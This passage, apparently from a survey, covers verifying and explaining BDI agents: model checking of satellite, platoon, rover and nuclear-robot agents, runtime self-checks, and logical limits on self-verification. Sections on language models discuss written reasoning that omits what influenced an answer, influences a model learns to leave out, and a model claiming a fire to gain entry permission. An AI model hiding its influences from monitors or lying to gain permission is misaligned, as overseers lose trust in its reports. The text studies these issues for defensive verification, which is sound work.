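Luckcuck and colleagues present the architecture as a template, with worked examples but no implementation. They recommend deciding what to store only after asking users and regulators what they need to know, and giving shorter answers in an emergency. They also note that the evidence about what explanations people prefer comes from small studies, including two with 30 and 38 participants.

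### When a language model explains itself

A language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. If such a model controls the patrol robot and someone asks why the robot went to waypoint 3, the model continues the conversation with an answer. It learned to write such answers from its training text, and it can produce one without looking up what caused the action.

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, point out that a language model has no separate store of the beliefs it expressed earlier in a conversation and has to work them out again from the text. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which collects questions that people would ask a household robot, says that without the robot's logs, a language model's answers can become plausible text unrelated to reality.

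An agent's explanation might still be right, because the network's internal activity may carry information about what led to the action, and some of that information may reach the explanation. There is no log of reasons to check the explanation against, so experimenters have to create the cause of an action themselves so that they know the correct answer in advance.

Engineers can train a habit into a model and then ask the model to describe it, as Betley and colleagues did in 2025. Suppose engineers train the patrol robot's model on thousands of choices in which it always takes the faster and riskier route, and the data never describes this habit. If the model then describes itself as a risk-taker, it cannot have copied the description from the new training data. But it might have said the same before the training, so the engineers would also need to question the original model, and perhaps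 another copy trained on cautious choices.

Such a test concerns general tendencies. A model that correctly describes itself as a risk-taker may still give a false reason for a particular trip to waypoint 3, just as people who know they are impatient can be wrong about why they lost their temper.

A more direct approach is to change the network's activity while it runs. Lindsey (2025) studied whether models can detect concepts that an experimenter inserts this way. Engineers could test the patrol robot similarly. They would find a pattern of activity that goes with the concept "water", add it to the network while the model is working on something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual.

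The control runs, which have no insertion, matter as much as the others. Suppose a model reports an insertion in 30 of 100 runs that have one and in 10 of 100 control runs. Then 30 of its 40 reports are correct. Its denials are much less informative, because 70 of the 160 are wrong.

The inserted pattern could also make the model more likely to write about water. The model could then mention water without having detected the insertion. A fairer test would require the model to report that something has changed before it writes anything about water.

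### Does the written reasoning contain the cause?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but something in the question can influence the answer without being mentioned in that text. The log of a Gwendolen agent is connected to the agent's actions differently, because the interpreter must select a plan before it can carry out a planned move.

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. One way to test this is to ask a question with and without a hint, which applies the earlier test of removing a reason. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it.

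An invented example shows why it matters how often a model mentions a hint that affected its answer. Suppose a hint changes the answer to 50 of 200 questions, and the model mentions the hint only when it had an effect. Before reading the model's reasoning, a reader would estimate a 25 per cent chance that the hint changed a given answer. The table shows how that estimate changes when the reasoning does not mention the hint.

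| Model mentions the hint in | Silent cases | Silent cases the hint decided | Chance that the hint decided a silent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 50 changed answers | 160 | 10 | 6% |
| 10 of the 50 changed answers | 190 | 40 | 21% |

When the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, that is useful evidence in the first row that the hint had no effect, but almost no evidence in the second. An operator who checks the reasoning for signs of an improper influence therefore needs to know how often the model mentions one when it is present, and a rate measured with harmless hints may not apply to influences that a model has learned to leave out.

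The results of tests like these apply only to the model tested. More training can change a model's behaviour without changing its description of that behaviour, or the other way round, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Programmers who change a plan in a Gwendolen agent do not have this problem, because the log records whichever plan the agent selects.

### Language models inside BDI agents

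A language model can also do part of a BDI agent's work and leave the rest to the symbolic program. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey such hybrids and sort them by the part of the agent that the learned model serves. They worry about a trend towards dropping beliefs, goals and intentions from the design once a powerful model is available, because engineers then lose the structure that makes an agent intelligible.

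How much of an explanation the log still supports depends on the language model's job.

| Language model's job | What the log still shows | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into commands or beliefs | The belief that triggered the plan | Whether the person meant that |
| Judging whether a plan applies | The judgement and the chosen plan | What the judgement was based on |
| Writing new plans | The plan that contained the action | Why the model wrote that plan |
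| Putting the answer into words | The plan and event behind the action | Whether the wording matches them |

*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a training program for child helpline counsellors that adds language models to a rule-based BDI agent. The models improve the conversation, while the rules control the scenario. The paper also summarises work by Frering and colleagues on a robot in which a language model translates what a person says into commands for the BDI agent and writes explanations of the robot's behaviour from the agent's state.

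This arrangement keeps the language model out of the decision, so the agent's log contains the real reason. The model can still misstate that reason when it writes the explanation. Given the patrol robot's log, it might plausibly write that the robot went to charge its battery so that it could complete the inspection, even though nothing in the log connects the two. A program could guard against this by requiring the model to cite the number of a logged step for every reason it gives, and by displaying that step next to the sentence.

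*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which programmers write plans and beliefs in ordinary language and a learned model determines whether a plan's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. Gwendolen does this step with a logical test that anyone can repeat by hand. NatBDI's log can record that the model classified "the corridor is passable" as following from "there is a small box in the corridor", but not the reason for that classification.

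Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues go further and have generative models write new plans while a BDI agent is running. The search back through the log works as before until it reaches a generated plan. An investigator can ask a programmer what a plan they wrote was for, but a language model's answer about a plan it generated raises all the problems described in the previous section.

### An agent that does not take the model's word

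Lawton and colleagues use a language model for nearly every stage of a BDI loop. The model extracts beliefs and a goal from a question, writes a plan, carries out the steps with tools such as web search, and later revises its stored plans. They call the design self-aware because their instructions tell the model how the rest of the program will use each output. This meaning is narrower than the one used so far, because the programmers give the model these facts and nobody checks whether it could report them about itself.

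The most useful idea for verification is that, after each step, the program ignores the model's report of whether it has met the step's condition and uses separate code to check. About 90 per cent of conditions have the simplest form, which requires only that a belief with a given name exists. For others, the language model translates the condition into a logic program, and as a last resort the system uses a language model to judge whether the condition is met.

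The simplest check confirms only that a value was stored under the expected name, so it can pass when the value is wrong. In one test question, the agent must work out how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record pace. The plan has to find his speed and store it as "denominator". In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead and got an answer of about 1.3 seconds, while the correct answer is about 17,000 hours. A check that "denominator" exists would accept either speed.

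The check can also reject good work. If the model finds the right value but stores it under an unexpected name, the code reports that the condition has failed. The check reliably detects whether the expected name is present, but it tests nothing else.

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires multi-step reasoning and tool use. It answered five correctly in a single attempt and seven when given three rounds, whereas people answer about 95 per cent of such questions correctly. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a BDI structure would add to a stronger model. The researchers also did not measure whether the agent's explanations were faithful.

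### Checking the action instead of the reason

If engineers cannot verify a language model's reasons, they can still verify which actions it is able to bring about. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, propose an arrangement in which the language model only makes suggestions and an outside program, the governor, authorises them. In a shortened form of their notation,

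p = LLM(w)

a = G(x, p)

where w is the information given to the model, p its proposal, x the state that the program stores outside the model, G the governor and a the action that the system carries out.

Suppose a language model now plans the patrol robot's route, and the norm about the bedroom at waypoint 3 still applies. The governor accepts a proposal only if it is one of the robot's 12 moves, and refuses the three moves that end at 3 when the clock shows that it is night. To verify it, engineers have to show that

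for every state x and every proposal p, G(x, p) is permitted in x.

Verifying the governor does not require analysing the language model. The governor treats every proposal as one of the 12 moves or as "anything else", and it is either day or night, so there are 13 × 2 = 26 cases to check. The result holds whatever the model outputs, even if somebody replaces the model. It still depends on a correct clock and accurate action descriptions. If an obstacle diverts move(0, 1) into the bedroom, this governor fails just as the Gwendolen agent did.

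Fan and Lan warn that a system may not enforce a goal or rule just because it is written in a text field. Many language agents store their plans as ordinary sentences, and the effect of those sentences depends on how the model interprets them next time. The model may not follow an instruction such as "never enter the bedroom at night", but the governor's refusal takes effect whatever the model writes.

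The Cognitive Control Architecture, one of the 42 recent systems that Fan and Lan review, represents the intended course of a task as a graph and calls a separate judging component when the agent departs from it. Such a check can catch an action that is permitted but unrelated to the task, such as a move to waypoint 2 when the operator asked for waypoint 1. But if the judging component is itself a language model, it is no longer possible to give a proof that covers every action the agent might propose. Fan and Lan's own proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that no second researcher has yet checked their classification of existing systems.

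A governor verifies that the system carries out only permitted actions, but it doesn't check the model's description of itself. If the model proposes a move to waypoint 2 and gives inspecting the window there as its reason, the governor approves the move because it is permitted. The approval is not evidence that the stated reason is the real one, though an operator who sees "approved" next to the whole message could easily think it is.

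The difference becomes dangerous when permission depends on a reason. Suppose the norm allows the robot to enter the bedroom at night if there is a fire. The governor should check the smoke alarm itself, because if it accepts the model's statement that there is a fire, the model can get permission to enter just by making that statement.

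## Where have these methods been applied, and at what cost?

Researchers have used AJPF to check agents for satellites, platoons of road vehicles, planetary rovers and nuclear inspection robots. Most of these agents ran only in simulation, though a few also controlled test hardware. Reported times for these checks ranged from ten seconds to about twelve hours. A check could take hours even though each agent kept only a few yes-or-no facts about itself.

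### A satellite with a broken thruster

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each overhead pass, so it may have to deal with a thruster failure without help from the ground. Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has thrusters for three axes, and each thruster can draw fuel through either of two lines.

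The agent represents a thruster by two facts: whether it is broken, and which fuel line it uses. The abstraction engine receives the pressures, current and voltage, and reports the thruster as broken if the output pressure falls below a threshold. A single rule decides whether a repair is possible:

```
B repairable(X, with(change_line(X))) :- B thruster_line(X, 1)
```

If thruster X is still on fuel line 1, the agent can repair it by switching it to line 2. If X is already on line 2, the agent abandons the manoeuvre and informs the leader, a separate agent that assigns positions in the formation but does not control a satellite.

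After switching the valves, the abstraction engine waits and then withdraws the report that the thruster is broken, without first checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the report and the agent abandons the manoeuvre. This works well if the pressure sensor is sound, but if the sensor is stuck at zero, the agent will change the fuel line of a healthy thruster and then abandon a manoeuvre it could have completed.

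With faults possible in all three thrusters, AJPF proved that if the satellite receives a plan for reaching its position, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding that position or that a thruster is broken. To prove that it reaches the position despite a fault in thruster x, the researchers needed further assumptions, including

□(A change_line(x) → ◊¬B broken(x))

This is an action description for the repair: after the agent changes the line, it eventually believes that the thruster works. The software withdraws the fault report whether or not the repair works, so the formula can be true even when line 2 has also ruptured. That case is excluded by a separate assumption that faults in x never make the agent give up. The proof therefore shows that the agent returns to its task after a successful repair.

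The researchers first tested the program in simulation, where an extra agent called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures, and on a physical test facility, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand. Model checking then led them to add plans for cases that testing had missed, such as a repaired thruster that reports a fault again.

In one of the smaller proofs, AJPF verified that a satellite tells the leader it is holding its position only if it believes that it is.

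### A car that joins a platoon

In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified the agent that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. To join, the agent needs to know whether the leader has agreed, whether its vehicle is in the right lane, whether it is close enough to the vehicle in front, and whether its automatic speed and steering controls are on.

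To let a car join in the middle, the leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then sends its agreement. The joining driver changes lane and the automatic speed control takes over. Automatic steering starts when the car is less than 20 metres from the one in front.

Checking this needs two tools. AJPF can examine the agent's code and beliefs, but it has no clocks, and it took around 12 hours to check a single agent. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, cannot read the agent's beliefs, but it checked a leader and three other vehicles in under 3 seconds. The researchers therefore simplified a different part of the system for each tool. For two vehicles, write V for a vehicle's controls, A for its agent and C for the radio link, with a prime for the simplified version, and let ∥ mean "running alongside". They then checked

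V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ (AJPF)

V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ (Uppaal)

where φₐ is the requirement on decisions and φₜ the requirement on timing. From these three results it follows that the complete system satisfies both.

The AJPF results also hold in the real surroundings because the simplified ones allow everything that can happen there, and more. For example, "a reply arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "a reply eventually arrives". The Uppaal result also holds for the real agent because the researchers treat its reasoning as instantaneous, so replacing it with a diagram of its inputs and outputs does not change the timing. The argument fails if one requirement combines timing with the agent's beliefs, as in "within five seconds, the vehicle believes that it has joined".

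It also relies on the diagram matching the agent's code. Kamali and colleagues drew the diagram by hand and tested it by extracting formulas from it and verifying them against the code.

Under one AJPF property, a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never receives the leader's agreement. A vehicle that started too early and received the agreement a second later would still satisfy this property. The paper also gives a stronger formula, which forbids the lane change until the agreement arrives.

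The researchers verified with Uppaal that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds. Their stated durations for the separate steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably includes further waits.

The most serious limitation is that the verified program omits the procedures for handling radio delays. The platoon should stay safe during a short delay and break up after a long one, but adding these two procedures made the agent too complex for AJPF to verify any property. The researchers ran the verified program in a driving simulator and on small outdoor vehicles.

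### A rover that waits until it is ready

Radio messages between Earth and Mars take 4 to 24 minutes, which is a reason to let a rover make more of its own decisions. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity. The agent visits waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and must not open the rover's arm or mast in strong wind.

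At the start, the agent has to know whether the wheels, arm and mast are ready. The researchers proved a rule about this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

(wheelsready ∧ armready ∧ mastready) = false → actions = []

The list of chosen actions stays empty until all three parts report that they are ready. The proof is about a separate Dafny model of the agent's decisions, so someone has to keep that model consistent with the Gwendolen program. The proof also assumes that the reports are true.

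AJPF checked the Gwendolen program itself, including whether the agent eventually believes it is at waypoint A after ordering a move there. A third tool checked the messages between the agent and the software that drives the wheels, arm and mast, and runtime monitors compared the wind and radiation readings with the assumptions of the Dafny model. Cardoso and colleagues did not model the battery, which they assumed always held enough charge, and they give no state counts or times.

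### A robot in a nuclear waste store

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. Each part of its software has a contract, and AJPF checked that the Gwendolen agent meets the guarantees in its contract. The agent has beliefs about the radiation at its current location and about where it is going. The belief going(0) means it is heading for the entrance, which is also the decontamination zone. One of the agent's plans applies only if it does not hold this belief and has detected no dangerous radiation.

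The agent's programmers call going(0) a bookkeeping belief. The agent writes it for its own use, so it can become outdated, like the earlier record of an intended inspection. If the agent failed to delete going(0) after decontamination, that plan would never apply again.

Later papers on inspection robots verify agents in other roles. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check a BDI agent that serves as the robot's safety function. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses tools other than AJPF to analyse an illustrative robot that monitors its own battery. The robot has three modes, in which it patrols normally, slows down when radiation rises, or stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

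### What the checks cost

The table adds the fuel check on the unmanned aircraft for comparison. A dash means that the researchers gave no figure.

| System | What it represents about itself | Tool | Property | States | Time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no faults possible | Its position and plan | AJPF | Reaches its position if its plans work | 33 | 10 s | Simulation, laboratory |
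| Satellite, thruster x can fail | Also the state of x | AJPF | Reaches its position if the repair works | 2,890 | 7 min | Simulation, laboratory |
| Satellite, any thruster can fail | Also the state of y and z | AJPF | Holds its position or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 min | Simulation, laboratory |
| Satellite reporting to its leader | Whether it is in position | AJPF | Reports only what it believes | 472 | 3 min | Simulation, laboratory |
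| One platoon vehicle | Its lane and controls | AJPF | No lane change without agreement | – | About 12 h | Simulation, small outdoor vehicles |
| Platoon of four | Progress of each manoeuvre | Uppaal | Joins within the time limits | – | Under 3 s | Simulation, small outdoor vehicles |
| Curiosity rover | Whether its parts are ready | Dafny | No action until all are ready | – | – | Simulation |
| Nuclear inspection rover | Where it is heading | AJPF | Keeps its contract | – | – | Simulation |
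| Unmanned aircraft | Its fuel level | AJPF | Deletes old fuel readings | 365 | Just under 2 h | Simulation |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a check takes. The aircraft check took about 20 seconds per state, while the Curiosity check by Ferrando and colleagues took about 0.005 seconds. The researchers used different computers, but that cannot explain a 4,000-fold difference. Dennis and colleagues found that AJPF slows down when an agent has to do a lot of logical inference to get from one state to the next.

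### Why the number of states grows so fast

If an agent receives n independent yes-or-no perceptions, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations at every step. Ten perceptions give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Computer scientists call this growth "state-space explosion". Even though AJPF skips states it has already visited, each new perception can double the number of states it must check.

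Checking the satellite took longer as the number of perceptions grew. The check without faults used two perceptions, each either present or absent, which gave 4 combinations per step, and it took 10 seconds. When thruster x could fail, there were four perceptions and 16 combinations, and the check took 7 minutes. When all three thrusters could fail, there were eight perceptions and 256 combinations, and the check took 79 minutes. The properties checked also differed, so these times do not isolate the effect of the perceptions.

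The abstraction engine has already removed most of the detail. *Verifying autonomous systems* notes that an agent rarely bases decisions on exact sensor values and is usually told only whether a value has crossed a threshold. This makes the search feasible, but the proof doesn't show whether the threshold is right.

### What it costs to shrink the search

Engineers can reduce the search by assuming that some things never happen. They can build the assumption into the substitute environment, which then supplies fewer combinations, or write it into the formula. A formula is easier for others to inspect, but AJPF has to turn it into an automaton and track that alongside the program. When Dennis and colleagues tried to state the repair assumptions for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. They therefore assumed that only thruster x could fail, so the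 proof does not cover faults in y or z.

Modular proofs reduce the search by checking agents separately. If two agents have ten perceptions each, AJPF has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations to check per step when it checks them together, but only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 when it checks them separately. An assumption about the agents' messages then links the results. In Dennis and colleagues' rescue example, one robot finds trapped people and another lifts the rubble. AJPF proved that the first robot sends a message after it finds someone, and that the second frees the person after it receives a message. If every message arrives, then whenever the first robot finds someone, the second eventually believes that the person is free.

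The linking assumption can exclude the most important cases. The proof about the satellites' leader agent assumes that every satellite the agent sends to a position eventually reports arriving. A satellite with a thruster beyond repair never will, so the proof that the formation assembles doesn't cover this case.

Separate proofs can also disagree about the meaning of a word they share. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent and proved that it accelerates only if it believes this is safe. For the meaning of "safe" they relied on an earlier proof about the physics of two cars, with a formula they print as

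x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A/2)ε² < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x is position, v is speed, f is the following car and l is the car in front. A is the maximum acceleration, b is the minimum braking the following car can rely on, B is the maximum braking of the car in front, and ε is the maximum reaction time.

For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = B = 5 m/s² and ε = 1 second, any gap above 1.4 metres is safe by this formula. But if the front car brakes just as the other begins to accelerate, the front car stops after 90 metres and the follower after 133.4, so the gap has to be at least 43.4 metres. The printed formula seems to lack a term, (A/b + 1)εv_f, for the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. This may be only a misprint, but the proof about the agent would succeed with either formula, because it treats "safe" as an input the agent receives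 from elsewhere.

### From a proof to a certificate

A regulator approves a whole machine, so a proof about its agent is one piece of the evidence. *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes different evidence for each layer: formal verification for the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and tests in real surroundings for the hardware. Engineers can organise this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes this process for an inspection rover with a battery monitor. The researchers analysed the hazards, derived 28 requirements, wrote them in a formal language and verified them on models of the system.

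Program model checking has an advantage here because it examines the code that will run. Luckcuck and colleagues add that the check happens before the agent operates, so it doesn't slow the agent down. They also suggest translating the verified formulas into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can judge whether the formulas express the right requirements. That would help with a formula such as the platoon property, whose weaker version is easy to mistake for the stronger one.

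Two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are relevant. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test in autonomous systems, and IEEE 7009 (2024) covers fail-safe design. Both are voluntary unless a regulator, law or contract requires them. An agent's log of its reasons could support a claim under IEEE 7001. For IEEE 7009, engineers might offer a proof that the satellite agent always abandons a manoeuvre when it believes a thruster is beyond repair, along with separate evidence that abandoning it is safe.

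### Evidence of industrial use

None of these studies reports a verified BDI agent in routine commercial service, and there seems to be no well-documented public example as of late 2026. Companies may use the methods without publishing the results. The Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during a short experiment in 1999, but the model checking before the flight covered only parts of the agent's software.

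The nuclear industry has shown the clearest interest. *Autonomous Nuclear Waste Management* (Aitken, Shaukat and colleagues) describes an agent-controlled robot for a waste-handling process that Sellafield Ltd and the National Nuclear Laboratory were developing for future use. The researchers demonstrated it in a laboratory with a small robot arm. At a workshop attended by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, nuclear operators presented four robotics projects. One was entirely remote-controlled, and the other three had some semi-autonomous functions. Companies have little reason to pay for verifying an agent when a human operator makes most of the robot's decisions.

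Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) were still calling for autonomous systems whose decisions are more transparent and easier to verify, particularly where people could be hurt. The reported effort helps to explain the slow uptake. A vehicle manufacturer can easily spare twelve hours of computing, but specialists had to write the platoon agent's program, substitute environment and timing model, and the result still did not cover what to do when the radio link fails.

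## Can a system verify itself?

A system can check parts of itself while it runs, such as whether a sensor still reports on time or whether a plan breaks a given rule. It cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is reliable, and a check that uses the system's own sensors can fail along with them.

### Staying within the certified bounds

A regulator certifies a machine for particular conditions, but the machine wears and its surroundings change. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) propose that the machine monitor whether it has left the bounds under which it was certified, or is about to, and if so try to stop the problem getting worse. They call this self-certification, although the machine does not issue itself a new certificate.

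The agent uses four models. The self-model describes the machine's components and how each should behave, and the safety model lists the bounds and assumptions from the certification. A task model covers the machine's jobs, and an interaction model covers what it must tell people. Runtime monitors compare events with the safety model and report to the agent, which decides whether to continue. For example, if a sensor should send 20 updates a second but sends only 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned and rely on others.

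In their main example, a drone must send its flight status to its user at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The self-model also contains a definition of a working antenna:

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the drone cannot send and reports a violation. But the drone may still be able to send, because the definition also counts an antenna as not working if it can send but not receive. Fisher and colleagues let the agent consider this possibility after the alarm, which might save the drone from an unnecessary emergency landing. Separate entries for sending and receiving would be better. Even then, it may be hard to tell which has failed, because the usual way to confirm that a message got through is to wait for a reply, which the drone cannot receive if its receiver has failed.

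The researchers described this architecture but did not build it. They expected to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long safety documents would be very hard. *Reliability and Safety of Autonomous Systems Based on Semantic Modelling for Self-Certification* (2021) presents a working program for one part of the job, diagnosing faults during a mission. Its developers ran it on a Husky robot in a confined-space mission for an offshore substation. The program has a small model of each sensed component's possible states and records how one component's state affects another's. It took 10 milliseconds to reach a diagnosis with 2,200 kilobytes of knowledge. The developers found that the time does not grow in proportion to the amount of knowledge, so a robot with twice as much might need much more than twice the time.

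Other researchers analyse the system while it runs. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes John Rushby's idea of "runtime certification", in which part of the certification takes place during operation. It also describes QoSMOS, a method that keeps a model's parameters consistent with the running system and uses probabilistic model checking to test whether the system still meets its reliability requirements.

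### Checks written into the agent

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) puts the checks inside the agent's own program, in a layer above its ordinary rules. Each check is a temporal-logic condition with a time interval and a frequency. If the condition fails, the agent makes a repair, which may change its goals or add and remove rules. Costantini built a prototype in DALI, a logic programming language for agents.

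*Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* gives the example of a robot that checks its battery. After a recharge, the charge should stay above "low" for six hours of normal use. If it doesn't, the robot stops and warns its user of a possible fault in the battery or the charging station. If the robot has been unusually busy, for instance drying up water from a burst pipe, a low battery is expected and the robot recharges. The paper also adds rules that the agent consults before an action, which permit or forbid the action in the present situation.

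Because these checks are part of the agent, they can examine its goals and plans as well as its actions. But they run only at intervals, so they can miss a brief violation. If the agent checks every ten minutes, it has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation that lasts three minutes. Costantini recommends checking more often or setting a stricter threshold.

The rules can also be wrong. One example is meant to make the agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. The printed rule has this form:

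ALWAYS (the agent has goal G, and G is unspecified or unapproved) ÷ drop(G)

The paper defines ÷ so that the agent carries out the action after it when the condition before it is violated. An approved goal violates this condition, so the agent would drop its approved goals and keep the unapproved ones. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER gives the intended rule. The error is probably a slip in an illustration, but a self-checking agent would apply the rule as written.

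Costantini also compared two programs that manage a queue without duplicate entries, one in ordinary Prolog and the other using DALI's record of past actions. With up to 500 entries, Prolog was slightly faster on small queues and DALI was faster on larger ones. The experiment does not show how much time periodic checking takes, because it left out the checking frequency, and both printed programs test for duplicates whenever they add an entry. In a separate analysis, Costantini found that the time for one round of checks grows in proportion to the number of conditions, and advised programmers to keep that number low.

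### Rules the agent has not seen before

Dennis and Fisher describe a more ambitious check in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, though it is still only a suggestion. A drone entering new airspace could compare its plans with local rules that its programmers never saw. It would do this on board as it entered, checking what it intends to do as well as what it has done.

The new rules would have to use terms that the agent's self-model already contains. A drone with beliefs about its height can apply "stay below 120 metres", but it cannot apply "do not fly over crowds" if it has no belief that corresponds to "crowd". It might then find no conflict with the rule and fly over a crowd.

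Speed would matter too. AJPF needed almost two hours to check one property of the unmanned aircraft's agent, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 100 kilometres in that time. The drone would have to receive the rules well in advance or wait at the border. Searching its plans for forbidden actions would be much faster, but would not show what those plans lead to in every situation.

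### Why no checker works for every program

No procedure can take any program at all and always determine correctly whether it will ever do a certain thing. Suppose somebody claims to have such a procedure, V, which determines whether a program will ever order a move to the bedroom. We can use V to write a program Q:

1. Q runs V on Q's own text. (A program can obtain its own text by a standard trick.)
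2. If V answers "never", Q orders a move to the bedroom.
3. If V answers "at some point", Q stops without ordering any move.

V is wrong about Q in both cases, so V cannot exist. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none has.

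These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but they do not make any particular robot unverifiable. A checker can succeed on many programs and give no answer on the rest, and engineers can write agents that are easy to check. If an agent has a finite number of states, a model checker can in principle visit them all.

The argument about Q also limits checkers for finite agents. If V could check every program that fits in a given amount of memory, and V itself fitted there with a little room to spare, then Q would fit too, and V would be wrong about it. So a checker that handles every program of a certain size has to be larger than those programs. An on-board checker therefore needs either more memory than the agent or a narrower task.

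Time is usually the tighter limit. Costantini notes that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. This means the memory needed grows manageably with the size of the problem, but all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. For an agent with 50 independent yes-or-no facts, visiting every possible state at a million per second would take about 36 years.

### Does the agent know what it believes?

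A system that verifies itself also needs correct beliefs about its beliefs. The standard logic of belief guarantees them with two introspection axioms, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out:

- Positive introspection: B p → B B p. If the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- Negative introspection: ¬B p → B ¬B p. If the agent does not believe p, it believes that it does not.

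An implemented agent can easily violate both. Suppose the patrol robot's agent keeps records of the form believes(at(0)) and answers questions about its beliefs by reading them.

| What the agent has stored | Does it believe at(0)? | Which axiom fails |
|---|---|---|
| at(0), but no record | Yes | Positive: it has no belief about this belief |
| believes(at(0)), but not at(0) | No | Negative: its record is out of date |
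| Neither | No | Negative: it has no record that the belief is missing |

Adding more records cannot fix the third case, because there is no end to the things an agent does not believe. The agent would need one record for "I have no belief about the door at waypoint 2", another for the door at waypoint 3, and so on.

The agent does better if it searches its beliefs whenever someone asks about them. If it finds at(0), it says that it believes at(0), and otherwise it says that it doesn't. This satisfies both axioms as long as every search finishes. But suppose one rule says the door is locked if it is secured, and another says it is secured if it is locked. A simple search will alternate between the two rules forever. A time limit prevents this, but the agent may then deny a belief that a longer search would have found. This was Konolige's reason for treating belief as a computation.

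### The knower paradox

Even an agent with unlimited time runs into trouble if it can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed this in 1960 with what is now called the knower paradox. In a slightly simplified form, it concerns the sentence

N: The robot does not know N.

We make three assumptions, each of which sounds harmless:

- (a) Whatever the robot knows is true.
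- (b) The robot knows that (a) holds, and knows what N means.
- (c) The robot knows everything that follows from what it knows.

They lead to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Suppose the robot knows N. Then N is true by (a), so the robot does not know N. This is impossible, so the robot does not know N.
2. But that is exactly what N states, so N is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used only (a) and the meaning of N. The robot knows both by (b), so by (c) it knows N.
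4. Step 3 contradicts step 1.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a language that cannot express N. In AJPF's property language, B applies only to an atomic statement, so no formula can refer to itself. Ordinary logics of knowledge also lack self-referential sentences unless someone adds them. DALI agents can come closer to the problem because their language lets them name its expressions and reason about those names.

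Another way is to divide knowledge into levels. First-level knowledge covers only sentences that do not mention knowledge, and second-level knowledge covers sentences about the first level. The sentence "the robot does not know this sentence at the first level" is then true, and the robot can know it at the second level without contradiction. But the robot can never make a statement about all of its knowledge at once, such as "everything I know is true".

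Real agents mostly avoid the paradox because (c) is false for them. A robot that knows only what it has stored, or can find within a second, may never reach step 3. In that case, N is true but the robot does not know it.

### Löb's theorem

A related result limits how far a reasoner can trust its own proofs. Let S be a system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □p now mean "S can prove p" (not "always p", as before). The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

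if S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

The formula □p → p states that S is right about p if it proves p. So S can vouch for its own reliability about p only if it can already prove p. Here is the proof in outline, following the version that Ahrenbach gives:

1. Suppose that S proves □p → p.
2. Because S can describe its own proofs, there is a sentence L equivalent to "if S can prove L, then p", or □L → p.
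3. If S can prove L, it can prove □L → p. It can also prove □L, because it can check that it has a proof of L. It can therefore prove p. So □L → □p.
4. Together with the first step, this gives □L → p.
5. But □L → p is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
6. Since S has proved L, it can prove □L, and by step 4 it can prove p.

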